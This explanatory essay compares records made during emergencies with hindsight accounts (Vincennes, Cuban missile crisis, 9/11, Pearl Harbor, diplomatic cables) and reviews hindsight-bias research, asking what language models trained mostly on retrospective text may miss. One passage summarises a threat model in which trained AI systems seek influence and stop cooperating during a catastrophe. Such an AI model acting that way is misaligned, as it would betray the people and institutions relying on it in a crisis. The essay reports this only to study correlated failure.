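# Crisis accounts written with hindsight and the records of decisions made during emergencies: what an AI trained on the first may fail to learn

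## What is the difference between a record made during an emergency and an account written afterwards?

An emergency produces two kinds of text. During a war, an epidemic or an accident, the people dealing with it keep logs, send messages, record radio traffic and write short reports without knowing how it will end. Histories, memoirs and inquiry reports come later, from people who do know. AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn much of what they can do from text. Some AI safety researchers worry that these models have learned about crises almost entirely from the later kind of text and may therefore judge badly in a crisis that has not yet ended. Whether they are right depends first on how much the two kinds of text differ, which one well-documented event helps to show.

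### One airliner and its altitude

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian military aircraft also used that airport, and members of the cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first picked it up, two missiles from Vincennes destroyed it, with some 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

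Much of the inquiry concerned whether the aircraft had been climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, or diving at the ship. Vincennes's Aegis combat system stored its radar data on magnetic tape, so Fogarty's team could compare what crew members remembered with what the system had recorded at the same moment.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tape (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
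|---|---|---|
| 38–40 | between 2,500 and 6,160 | 9,800 (the captain's air-warfare adviser) |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 (a tracking operator) |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 (the combat systems coordinator) |
| 15 | about 11,000 | 7,700 (an air intercept controller) |
| 10, first missile launched | 12,950 | 7,800 (the same tracking operator) |
| 8, missile strikes | 13,500 | 7,000 (the missile system supervisor) |

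These memories put the aircraft too high early on and too low at the end, so together they describe a dive when it was climbing steadily. The tracking operator's two figures alone imply a descent of 4,200 feet over a period in which the tape recorded a climb of 4,550. He told the inquiry about the 7,800 feet: "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Other recollections match the tape. Crew members on USS Sides, a frigate some 18 miles away, remembered the aircraft rising. Vincennes's own radio operators had also implied a climb in their recorded challenges to the aircraft, which gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

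Fogarty could explain one of the low figures. The air controller supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. It did pass through roughly that height, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. The supervisor remembered a real altitude but wrongly placed it before the decision to fire.

That does not explain what people said before the captain fired. The crew member who relayed the air picture testified that he had called out a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. Fogarty thought the crew member might have misread his display, or read out ranges that others heard as altitudes. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he had decided the contact was an F-14 on an attack run and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded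 in his review that the inquiry had not reconciled the reports of a descent with the tape.

A recording of the altitude calls might have helped, but the two internal voice circuits that carried them are not on the list of circuits taped that day, which the U.S. Department of Defense included in a fuller release of the same report. Analysts also could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles. The event is unusually well documented, but the records are incomplete for the moment when the decision was made.

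The messages sent that day were wrong. Twenty-five minutes after firing, the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. By the afternoon the regional command knew that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai, but it still reported a "probable F-14" in its update. More than nine hours after firing, the ship told its commander in a written report that the plane had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe had similar information when he first spoke to the press. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe described a plane diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

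Thirty years later, *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a retelling by the director of the Navy's history command, gave a tidier account that traces the "descent" to a reused track number. Vincennes had first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number that Sides was using, 4131, and the old number passed to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's version, the captain asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now belonged to the jet. Parts of this fit the fuller release. It shows a British warship sending out 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft about three minutes before the firing, an entry blanked in the version first made public. It also shows track 4474 flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 that two crew members recalled for the airliner. But that track was at 11,900 feet when a Vincennes operator looked at it,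 Fogarty's timeline has no entry in which the captain asks about it, and Fogarty had concluded that no mix-up of tracks occurred on the data link between the ships. Cox may well be right, but he presents his explanation as settled fact, and someone who read only his version would not learn that the people who examined the tapes in 1988 had left the question open.

### Records, accounts and what the captain had to go on

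A *record made at the time* is a log, message, recording or report that someone produces during an emergency, before anyone knows its outcome. The Aegis tape and the recorded radio challenges are examples. A *retrospective account* is a text about an emergency by someone who already knows how it ended. Fogarty's report and Cox's essay are examples, as is the crew's testimony, because the witnesses knew by then that they had shot down an airliner.

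Both records made during an emergency and accounts written afterwards can be right or wrong. The tape had the correct altitude, but the first message about an F-14 was wrong. Afterwards, Fogarty was right, but several of his witnesses were wrong. The boundary between the two is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. The ship's report that evening was a *situation report*, a short dated summary of what is known so far, which organisations issue repeatedly during an emergency. Its writers knew that the missiles had struck, but they still described an F-14, hours after their superiors had heard that an airliner was missing.

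One document can contain both kinds of text. Fogarty's minute-by-minute timeline mixes tape data, radio transcripts and later testimony, and he underlined the entries that came from the tape so that readers could distinguish them from the rest. Language models usually receive such reports as plain text, without the underlining.

The third term is the *decision context*: what a decision-maker knew, did not know, could still find out and could still do at a given moment. Captain William Rogers's context in the last minute was roughly as follows. He knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, that the aircraft was not answering, and that his crew had reported a military transponder code. (The code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas.) He did not know that the contact was an airliner or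 that it was climbing. He could have found out that it was climbing, because the small text display at his adviser's console showed its altitude, though the large screens in front of him could not. One officer had stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it. He could also have kept waiting, as he had when the aircraft passed 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would fire. By Crowe's estimate he could not wait much beyond 10 miles, with the contact closing at five or six miles a minute.

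The sentence "Vincennes shot down a climbing airliner" is true, but Rogers didn't know that the aircraft was climbing or that it was an airliner. A writer who knows the outcome can still try to put the reader in his position. Fogarty tried to do this by arranging his findings so that reviewers would have essentially the same data as the ship had. The reviewers still disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Two weeks later, Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item would have settled the issue.

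### How a language model learns from such texts

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, the model goes through a very large collection of text and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next piece, a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. For a text made of pieces x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, this means lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The same formula applies whether or not the writer knew how events would end. To predict both kinds of text well, a model has to learn what people write when they know the outcome, as in a history, and what they write when they don't, as in a ship's log.

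After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests. These later stages can teach habits that are rare in the pretraining text, such as asking for missing information before acting. The mix of sources in that text therefore does not by itself determine how the finished model will behave.

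### Four claims in one argument

The worry about hindsight sounds like a single thought. It consists of four claims:

1. Most of the text that exists about crises is retrospective.
2. Knowing the outcome changes what people put into such texts and what they leave out.
3. Records made at the time are mostly missing from the text on which developers train models.
4. A system trained on this mixture will decide worse in a live emergency than it otherwise would.

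These claims can each be true or false independently of the others. Retrospective accounts could far outnumber records and still do little harm if their writers quoted the logs at length and reported uncertainty faithfully. Training collections could hold plenty of raw logs even if hindsight distorted every history. A model trained without the records could still decide well, because later training gave it the missing practice or because good retrospective accounts teach what matters. A model could also do badly in emergencies for an unrelated reason, such as losing track of long inputs, so a poor test result would not by itself show that hindsight was the cause.

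The first and third claims are about quantities of text, so in principle someone could check them by counting. The second belongs to psychology and the study of history. Only the fourth is about how AI systems behave, and testing it requires experiments on them.

The Vincennes case illustrates the second claim, but it can't prove any of the claims because it is only one case, and an exceptionally well recorded one. It also shows how accounts accumulate. The report lists 318 exhibits, including deck logs, message files and transcripts of radio traffic, which Fogarty's timeline condenses into a few pages. Others then wrote about the report. In 1992, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, described a series of recent studies of the incident that centred on stress in decision making.

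The case also counts against a simple version of the argument. Fogarty's retrospective report is a far better source for teaching a system what happened in those seven minutes than the messages of 3 July, which had the wrong aircraft flying in the wrong direction. But the messages show people who were wrong and didn't yet know it, which most later accounts do not. It is still an open question in the fourth claim whether a model needs to see that in order to decide well.

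### Why a shared source matters

A second adviser may catch what the first one misses, but only if the second has learned from something else. Aboard Vincennes, three other watchstanders backed up the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it was not clear they had reached that view independently. The regional commander had no usable live data link and had to rely on the cruiser's own identification when agreeing to the engagement. The captain of Sides, working from his own radar, judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the more advanced ship had better information.

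Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. If accounts written with hindsight leave a gap in a model's judgement, a government, a hospital and a power company that consult three different models in the same crisis may all get advice with that same gap.

The concern about AI systems failing at the same moment goes back to Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano described a society that hands more and more of its work to automated systems until it can no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them break down together. He expected this to happen in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war or a natural disaster. The cause he had in mind was that training had accidentally produced systems that seek influence, and that these would stop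 cooperating once a catastrophe served them better. He did not discuss histories or hindsight. The argument about crisis accounts also concerns simultaneous failure, but attributes it to a gap shared by the systems' training data. Dung and Mai raise the same question about AI safety measures, where several layers of protection help only to the extent that they do not fail under the same conditions.

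## How does knowing the outcome change what people write?

In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring how knowing an outcome affects people's judgements. They began measuring how it affects what people write only much later. The many experiments on judgement mostly agree. There is less research on texts, and its results are more mixed, although language models learn from texts.

### Four endings to one war

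Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage was about the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought on terrain that suited them, and British commanders used to war on the plains suffered several minor defeats. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war ended, each with a different ending, only one of which was true. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage, using percentages that added up to 100.

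| Ending | Average probability from readers who learned no ending (%) | Average probability from readers who learned that this ending happened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff used the same design for a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and for two psychotherapy cases. He ran the war and the riot twice each, with different students, which made six trials with four possible endings each, or 24 comparisons. In all 24, readers who had learned of an ending gave it a higher average probability than readers who had not. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

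The effect looks larger in odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. For the British victory, the odds rose from 0.51 (0.338/0.662) to 1.34 (0.572/0.428), a factor of 2.6. Across the 24 endings the factor averaged 1.96, so reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The factor tended to be larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Only about 2 per cent of readers who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent.

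Knowing the ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among students who thought the British had won and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had. This may be the more important result for the study of texts, because all historians choose which facts to include, while they rarely print probabilities.

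These readers may not have made a mistake. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas, and Fischhoff conceded that revising an estimate could be reasonable. Nobody can calculate the true chance of a British victory in a war that happened once. In his other two experiments, Fischhoff avoided this problem by asking how people would answer if they did not know the ending. He gave 80 students the passages with an ending and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still put the reported ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than people who had not known it. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

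This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable than it was once it is known. It affects memory too. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

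Later experiments suggest the bias is less uniform. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first put its probability at 58.85 per cent. When then asked to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome, they lowered their estimate to 49.22 per cent, a drop about as large as the usual bias. They did much better than Fischhoff's students. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an effect in the opposite direction. After learning an outcome, participants rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before. Yet their memories of what they had expected still shifted 7.2 points towards what happened, so a person can apparently be surprised by an event and also misremember how surprising it was.

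People can misremember their earlier beliefs even when they never learn the outcome. Von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, surveyed people within days of the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in March 2014 and again a year later, when the aircraft was still missing. By then, opinion had moved towards a technical failure. One group of 58 had originally given that explanation 21 per cent on average, but gave it 41 per cent when they tried to reproduce their answers. Only 100 of the original 432 respondents took part in the second survey, but a laboratory experiment with 94 people and a fictional missing ferry found the same pattern. The bias was about as large for people who had only a plausible guess as for people who had learned the cause. In a long emergency, someone writing a log entry in the third week may therefore already misstate what they believed in the first.

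### Good decisions that turn out badly

A writer can describe the odds correctly and still be unfair to the person who faced them. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. To separate this from hindsight bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told readers the odds so that knowing the result could not change their estimate of them.

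In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and twenty students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

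Baron and Hershey then used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because students might suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something. With the wheel, the person choosing could not have known more than the students did. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

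Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that outcomes again affected the ratings when researchers repeated the medical experiment with 692 people, following a plan they had registered in advance.

Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can be relevant. When a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the warning signs were strong. Relying on the outcome becomes an error once the judge has all the information that the decision-maker had. People writing about real emergencies seldom have all of it, because the records have gaps, as they did for the consoles aboard the Vincennes. Some of what looks like outcome bias in a history may therefore be a fair inference about what the records leave out, and a reader usually can't tell which it is.

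### Wikipedia before and after the event

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of every article, so researchers can compare an article from before an event with the same article afterwards. Von der Beck and other psychologists made this comparison for a broad range of events. They found no hindsight bias in most articles. The exception was articles about disasters, which presented the disaster as more likely and more foreseeable after the event than the earlier versions had.

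The article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in March 2011, shows how this can happen without anyone writing a false sentence. According to von der Beck, the version from eight weeks after the accident was highly suggestive of a disaster, mainly because editors had added facts that people knew before March 2011 but that the earlier version lacked, including the risks of that type of reactor. It is debatable whether this made the article worse, since the earlier version could be called deficient and the accident prompted someone to fix it. But someone reading only the later version can't tell how little prominence the encyclopedia gave those risks before the accident.

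New information comes out after a disaster, so comparing versions of real articles cannot show that knowing the outcome caused the change. Von der Beck tested whether it does by giving 176 people the same eleven short newspaper items about a fictitious dam in Spain and telling only some of them that the dam had collapsed. Everyone then wrote a Wikipedia-style article, alone or with others, under rules like Wikipedia's on neutrality and verifiable facts. Three raters scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

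Articles by writers who knew of the collapse had an average score of 2.49, compared with 1.92 for the others. Knowing the outcome accounted for about an eighth of the variation in scores (η² = 0.125). Whether people wrote alone or together made no difference. The more likely and inevitable an author considered the collapse, the more the article suggested it. The effect is clear, but even the writers who knew averaged below the middle of the scale, so most of them did not make the collapse seem obvious.

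Von der Beck also tested how such articles affect readers. In one experiment, 135 people read about Sayano-Shushenskaya, a Russian hydroelectric station. Some got only general information, some also learned of an accident there, and some learned of the accident and then read the Wikipedia article, which earlier research had found to contain hindsight bias. Those who read the article considered the accident more inevitable than those who only knew of it, by 0.62 of a standard deviation. They also rated it more likely, by 0.38 of a standard deviation, but both that difference and the difference in foreseeability could be due to chance.

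That comparison mixes a biased article with simply having more to read. Two further experiments avoid the problem because everyone read a version of the Fukushima article:

- Among 446 people from six countries, those who read the later version rated the accident 1.21 points likelier on an 11-point scale than those who read the version from before it. They also rated it 0.27 points more foreseeable on a 5-point scale, but no more inevitable.
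- Among 144 Americans and Vietnamese, the Americans' average likelihood rating was 7.80 after the later version and 6.69 after the earlier one. The Vietnamese averages of 5.19 and 4.88 did not differ reliably.

All of these participants were studied after the Fukushima accident, and most presumably knew about it, so the article changed the views of people who already knew the outcome. Part of the change may be justified, since someone who learns about a reactor's known risks has reason to think an accident more likely, but the experiments do not separate that part from bias.

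Von der Beck uses a theory of how people explain events to account for why the bias appears with disasters and not, say, elections. In this theory, people who learn of an event look for its causes, favour the facts that fit what happened, and end up with a causal story that makes the outcome seem natural. If they cannot find such a story, the bias does not appear. People strongly want an explanation for a disaster, partly so they can prevent the next one, and the inquiries that follow supply many possible causes. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, pursued the question in one field study and three experiments, all in the context of Wikipedia.

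For other events, Wikipedia may show less hindsight bias than individuals do. Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, found this for a state election by surveying people before and after the result and having others rate the Wikipedia article from both times. This is evidence against assuming that every retrospective text contains its writers' hindsight bias. But the study covers only one election, and emergencies resemble the category of events in which Wikipedia did worse.

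### Hindsight in news reports

Journalists often write within hours of an outcome, and with fewer constraints on tone than an encyclopedia editor. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators marked passages in 50 English news articles that were likely to trigger any of nine cognitive biases in a reader. For hindsight bias, they looked for text that presents an outcome as predictable and understates the uncertainty beforehand, for example by saying that anyone could have seen it coming. An article did not count if it called the critics right in retrospect but reported that analysts had been divided.

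After a third annotator settled the disagreements, 11 of the 50 articles contained at least one such passage, with 19 passages in total, about 3 per cent of everything marked. The two annotators agreed better on which articles contained hindsight bias than on any of the other eight biases (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they agreed worst of all on the exact words that expressed it.

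This rate can't be generalized to all journalism, because the articles cover a few contested topics, such as COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine, and come from a collection already used to study persuasion techniques. Fettach and De Bie also had no versions written before each event, so they measured how a text presents its outcome, not whether it distorts what people had known. Their method could miss an article that leaves out failed predictions but contains no phrase that signals hindsight.

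Language models did poorly at spotting these passages. Six of them, each shown ten annotated examples, found hindsight bias in 7.5 articles on average where the annotators had found it in 11. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 1.7. The models had a one-line definition while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions might help. For now, a developer who used one of these models to filter hindsight out of a text collection would miss much of it.

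### Two crises on tape

Researchers can sometimes compare a participant's later account of a real emergency with a recording, as Fogarty did for the Vincennes. President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, attended most of those meetings and wrote a memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, after his death. The tapes became public much later. Sheldon Stern, for many years the historian at the Kennedy Library, compared the memoir with the tapes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012).

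In the memoir, Robert Kennedy is an early sceptic of attacking Cuba who supports a naval blockade. On the tape of the first evening, 16 October, he raises the possibility of an invasion and wonders about a pretext, perhaps an incident at the Guantanamo base or a way to "sink the *Maine* again". The loss of that ship preceded the war with Spain in 1898. He did change his mind, at least for a time, and a State Department lawyer's notes of 19 October record him arguing against a surprise attack because of the memory of Pearl Harbor. The memoir's account is closer to this later position than to his first one.

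*Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, differs more from the tape on how the crisis ended. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In a private letter the day before, he had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy suggests answering the private letter and ignoring the public demand, and this resolves the dilemma. On the tape, several advisers argue for versions of that idea, and the president doubts that it will work. He keeps returning to the Turkish missiles and says that most people would consider the exchange "a very fair trade". That night Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be removed. According to the published memoir, the president had long intended to remove them, and there was no bargain. Theodore Sorensen,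 who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that the diaries behind it had been more explicit and that he had toned them down.

Hindsight bias explains only part of this. Robert Kennedy was also a politician, and the deal was still secret when he wrote. But the crisis had ended peacefully, which made firmness and a clever reply seem enough to explain the outcome. Someone who read only the memoir would learn that lesson, but not that the president spent much of the worst day arguing for a concession that most of his advisers opposed.

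The recordings of 11 September 2001 come from the military's Northeast Air Defense Sector, which was responsible for the airspace where the four hijacked airliners were flying. In May 2003, officials of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, testified to the national commission investigating the attacks. The commission's staff later obtained the sector's tapes, and *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) sets out the differences between the testimony and the tapes.

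| Event | Officials' testimony, May 2003 | Tapes and other records from the day |
|---|---|---|
| Sector hears that United 93 is hijacked | 9:16 | 10:07, four minutes after it crashed; hijackers had taken it over at 9:28 |
| Sector hears of trouble with American 77 | 9:24, as a hijacking | 9:34, as a missing aircraft, about three minutes before it hit the Pentagon |
| Reason for launching fighters from Langley, Virginia | American 77, United 93 or both | A false report that American 11 was still flying towards Washington |

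American 11 hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, but at 9:21 an air traffic controller passed on a report that it was still in the air, and the sector launched fighters to meet it. The officials' version left out this mistaken report and described the launch as a response to aircraft that really were on their way. Their testimony implied that the military had 47 minutes' warning before United 93 crashed, when it had none.

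Anyone who knows which aircraft crashed where will find it hard to keep a fifth, imaginary threat in the story, since it explains none of the crashes. That fits the psychologists' account of how people build causal stories, but the officials also had reputations to protect. The commission referred their testimony to the Pentagon's inspector general, who found no evidence that it was knowingly false. Whatever the cause, the mistaken belief behind the launch had dropped out of the official account within two years.

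### When historians and inquiries get it right

One objection is that the commission's report and Stern's book are themselves retrospective accounts. Careful historians knew about hindsight before psychologists measured it. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, in which she observed that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. In her book, she tried to show the conflicting meanings that the signals had before the attack.

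People can show hindsight bias even when they try to avoid it. The writers in von der Beck's dam experiment had rules on neutrality, but their articles still leaned towards the collapse. Von der Beck notes that in a 1977 experiment Fischhoff told participants about hindsight bias and asked them to avoid it, without success. In several studies, thinking through how events might have turned out differently has worked better. The people who lowered their estimates from 58.85 to 49.22 per cent show that asking directly for the earlier perspective can sometimes recover it.

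Hindsight is a particular problem for inquiries, because they usually start from the bad outcome they exist to explain. *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning* (2003), a paper on patient safety, warns that investigators who work backwards from an outcome may miss why people's actions made sense to them at the time. For example, an investigator who asks only which decision led to the loss of American 77 has no reason to mention the false report that American 11 was still flying, although that report explains why the fighters took off at 9:30.

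In the successful cases, investigators checked what people said against a record that did not depend on anyone's memory. The 9/11 commission needed a subpoena to get the military's records, and until then it had only testimony. Where no recording exists, even a careful historian has to rely on notes and recollections. On 17 October 1962, the president was away campaigning and his advisers met at the State Department, where his microphones could not record them. Those discussions helped move the group from an air strike towards a blockade, and for an account of them historians must rely on what the participants wrote down, including *Thirteen Days*.

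## Which warnings and events survive in later accounts?

If a history of 11 September 2001 left out the false report about American 11, readers would think that all of the morning's warnings concerned real threats. Such an account can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate and its wording shows no hindsight bias.

### Sentences nobody could have written at the time

Historians can't include everything, and they mostly choose which events to keep based on their consequences. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that consequences also shape the sentences historians write. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), explains the argument with Danto's example, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence describes an event in 1618, but nobody could have written it that year, because it also refers to the end of the war in 1648. Danto called this a *narrative sentence*,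 one that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one.

Even a complete record of events as they happened would lack some of the descriptions found in later accounts. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who learns of everything the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler would have recorded rebels throwing royal officials out of a window in Prague, but not the start of a thirty-year war, because no one yet knew how long the war would last.

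Accounts of emergencies contain many such sentences. "The first case of the epidemic" and "the warning that officials ignored" both describe an event by what came after it. In records made at the time, the first case is a patient with a fever and the warning is one message among others.

Philosophers have disputed how much this proves. Louis Mink and Paul Roth objected that the Ideal Chronicler makes no sense, because the idea assumes a single fixed set of things that "really happened", independent of how anyone describes them. Van den Akker replies that they are partly right but overstate the problem, since Danto needed only a perfect witness. *What did Danto show?* accepts the argument but denies that it is special to history, since biologists also cannot tell that a population has begun to split into two species until many generations later. It also denies that the argument matters much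 in practice, since everyone already knows that an explanation which depends on the future has to wait.

That seems right for historians and biologists, who can wait, but the argument has a practical side for people in an emergency, who can't. A duty officer may learn from further reports where an aircraft is or whether it is climbing, but not which of the day's reports will later count as the one that mattered.

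### The other signals before Pearl Harbor

American intelligence had plenty of relevant materials before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's conclusion, in her history of the attack, that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant ones", meaning signals that pointed elsewhere or to nothing. In Washington, reports relevant to Pearl Harbor competed for attention with a vast number from the war in Europe. Japan was also running an elaborate deception. American forces had already gone on alert in June, July and October of that year, and no attack had followed.

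Wohlstetter added that no single person or agency ever had all the signals at once. Only a few people saw the decoded Japanese messages, and only briefly. Each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way. None of the last-minute estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor. A history that prints the relevant messages in order therefore shows readers a collection that nobody had in 1941. Even that collection could not have settled whether the attack would happen until very late, because Japan did not make its final decision until the last minute.

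Wohlstetter could include the irrelevant signals because a congressional committee had published 39 volumes of testimony and documents, and because her book had more than 400 pages. A writer with ten pages would have to leave material out, and the alert of 25 July would be an obvious cut.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto and Wohlstetter argued from examples, but Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, measured how closely the judgements of people at the time agree with those of later historians. They used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979, most of them on routine matters such as officials' travel. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's official published record of its foreign policy.

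Risi and colleagues inferred how important diplomats thought each cable was from the way the diplomats had marked it. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 pieces of information attached to them, each with a positive or negative weight. A secret classification raised a cable's score, as did the marking "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable. A label for routine administration lowered the score. The researchers added up the weights to estimate each cable's importance at the time, then predicted that historians would select every cable that scored above a cut-off.

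Two numbers describe how good such predictions are. *Precision* is the share of the predicted cables that historians did select, and *recall* is the share of the selected cables that the prediction caught. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It equals 1 when there are no errors of either kind and is low if either number is low. The researchers calculated it for the full collection and for smaller samples that contained all the selected cables but fewer of the others. The last column below follows from the formula and gives the score for predicting that historians would select everything.

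| Unselected cables for each selected one | Best F1 from the diplomats' markings | F1 for predicting every cable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (the full collection) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The score falls from 0.86 to 0.05 because the number of unselected cables grows. The diplomats' judgement is the same in every row. A test that flags 90 per cent of the selected cables and 10 per cent of the rest would have an F1 of 0.90 if the two groups were equal in size. With 1,132 unselected cables for each selected one, its F1 would be 0.016, because the wrongly flagged cables would outnumber the right ones by more than a hundred to one. On the full collection, the diplomats' markings still scored more than twenty times higher than marking every cable as selected, so they carried information, but not nearly enough to find so few cables among so many.

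There is also evidence that the diplomats recognised major events well. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. This is compatible with a low F1, because historians may print only a few of the many cables a revolution produces. Diplomats could know that Iran mattered and still fail to guess which cables about it historians would print.

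To approximate Danto's Chronicler, Risi and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on the text and markings of cables from 1973 to 1978, along with the historians' selections from those years. They then tested it on the cables of 1979, of which historians had selected 168. The model flagged 200 cables, including 27 of the 168, for an F1 of 0.14. The diplomats' markings flagged 770, including 17 of the 168, for an F1 of about 0.04. The model and the markings had only three correct cables in common.

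The model's F1 score may understate its performance. Of its 173 wrong predictions, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct ones, and counting those as correct would raise the score to 0.24. The model was also useful as a filter. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), a version tuned for filtering discarded 96 per cent of the cables and kept 80 per cent of those that historians had selected. In the same article, the sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the work, pointed out that the selection reflected the subjective judgement of a few historians.

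One of the selected cables that the model scored lowest came from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Its sender had filed it as administrative and left it unclassified. It became historic because attitudes later changed, which no one could have predicted from the cable traffic of the 1970s.

The cables that historians passed over show more about an official's day than the surprises do. Historians printed 17 of the 770 cables from 1979 that looked most important by their markings. Some of the other 753 were duplicates in substance, but the 25 that ranked highest were almost all secret, and many were urgent. An official had to read such messages and decide what to do about them, and someone who learns diplomacy from the published volumes will see few of them.

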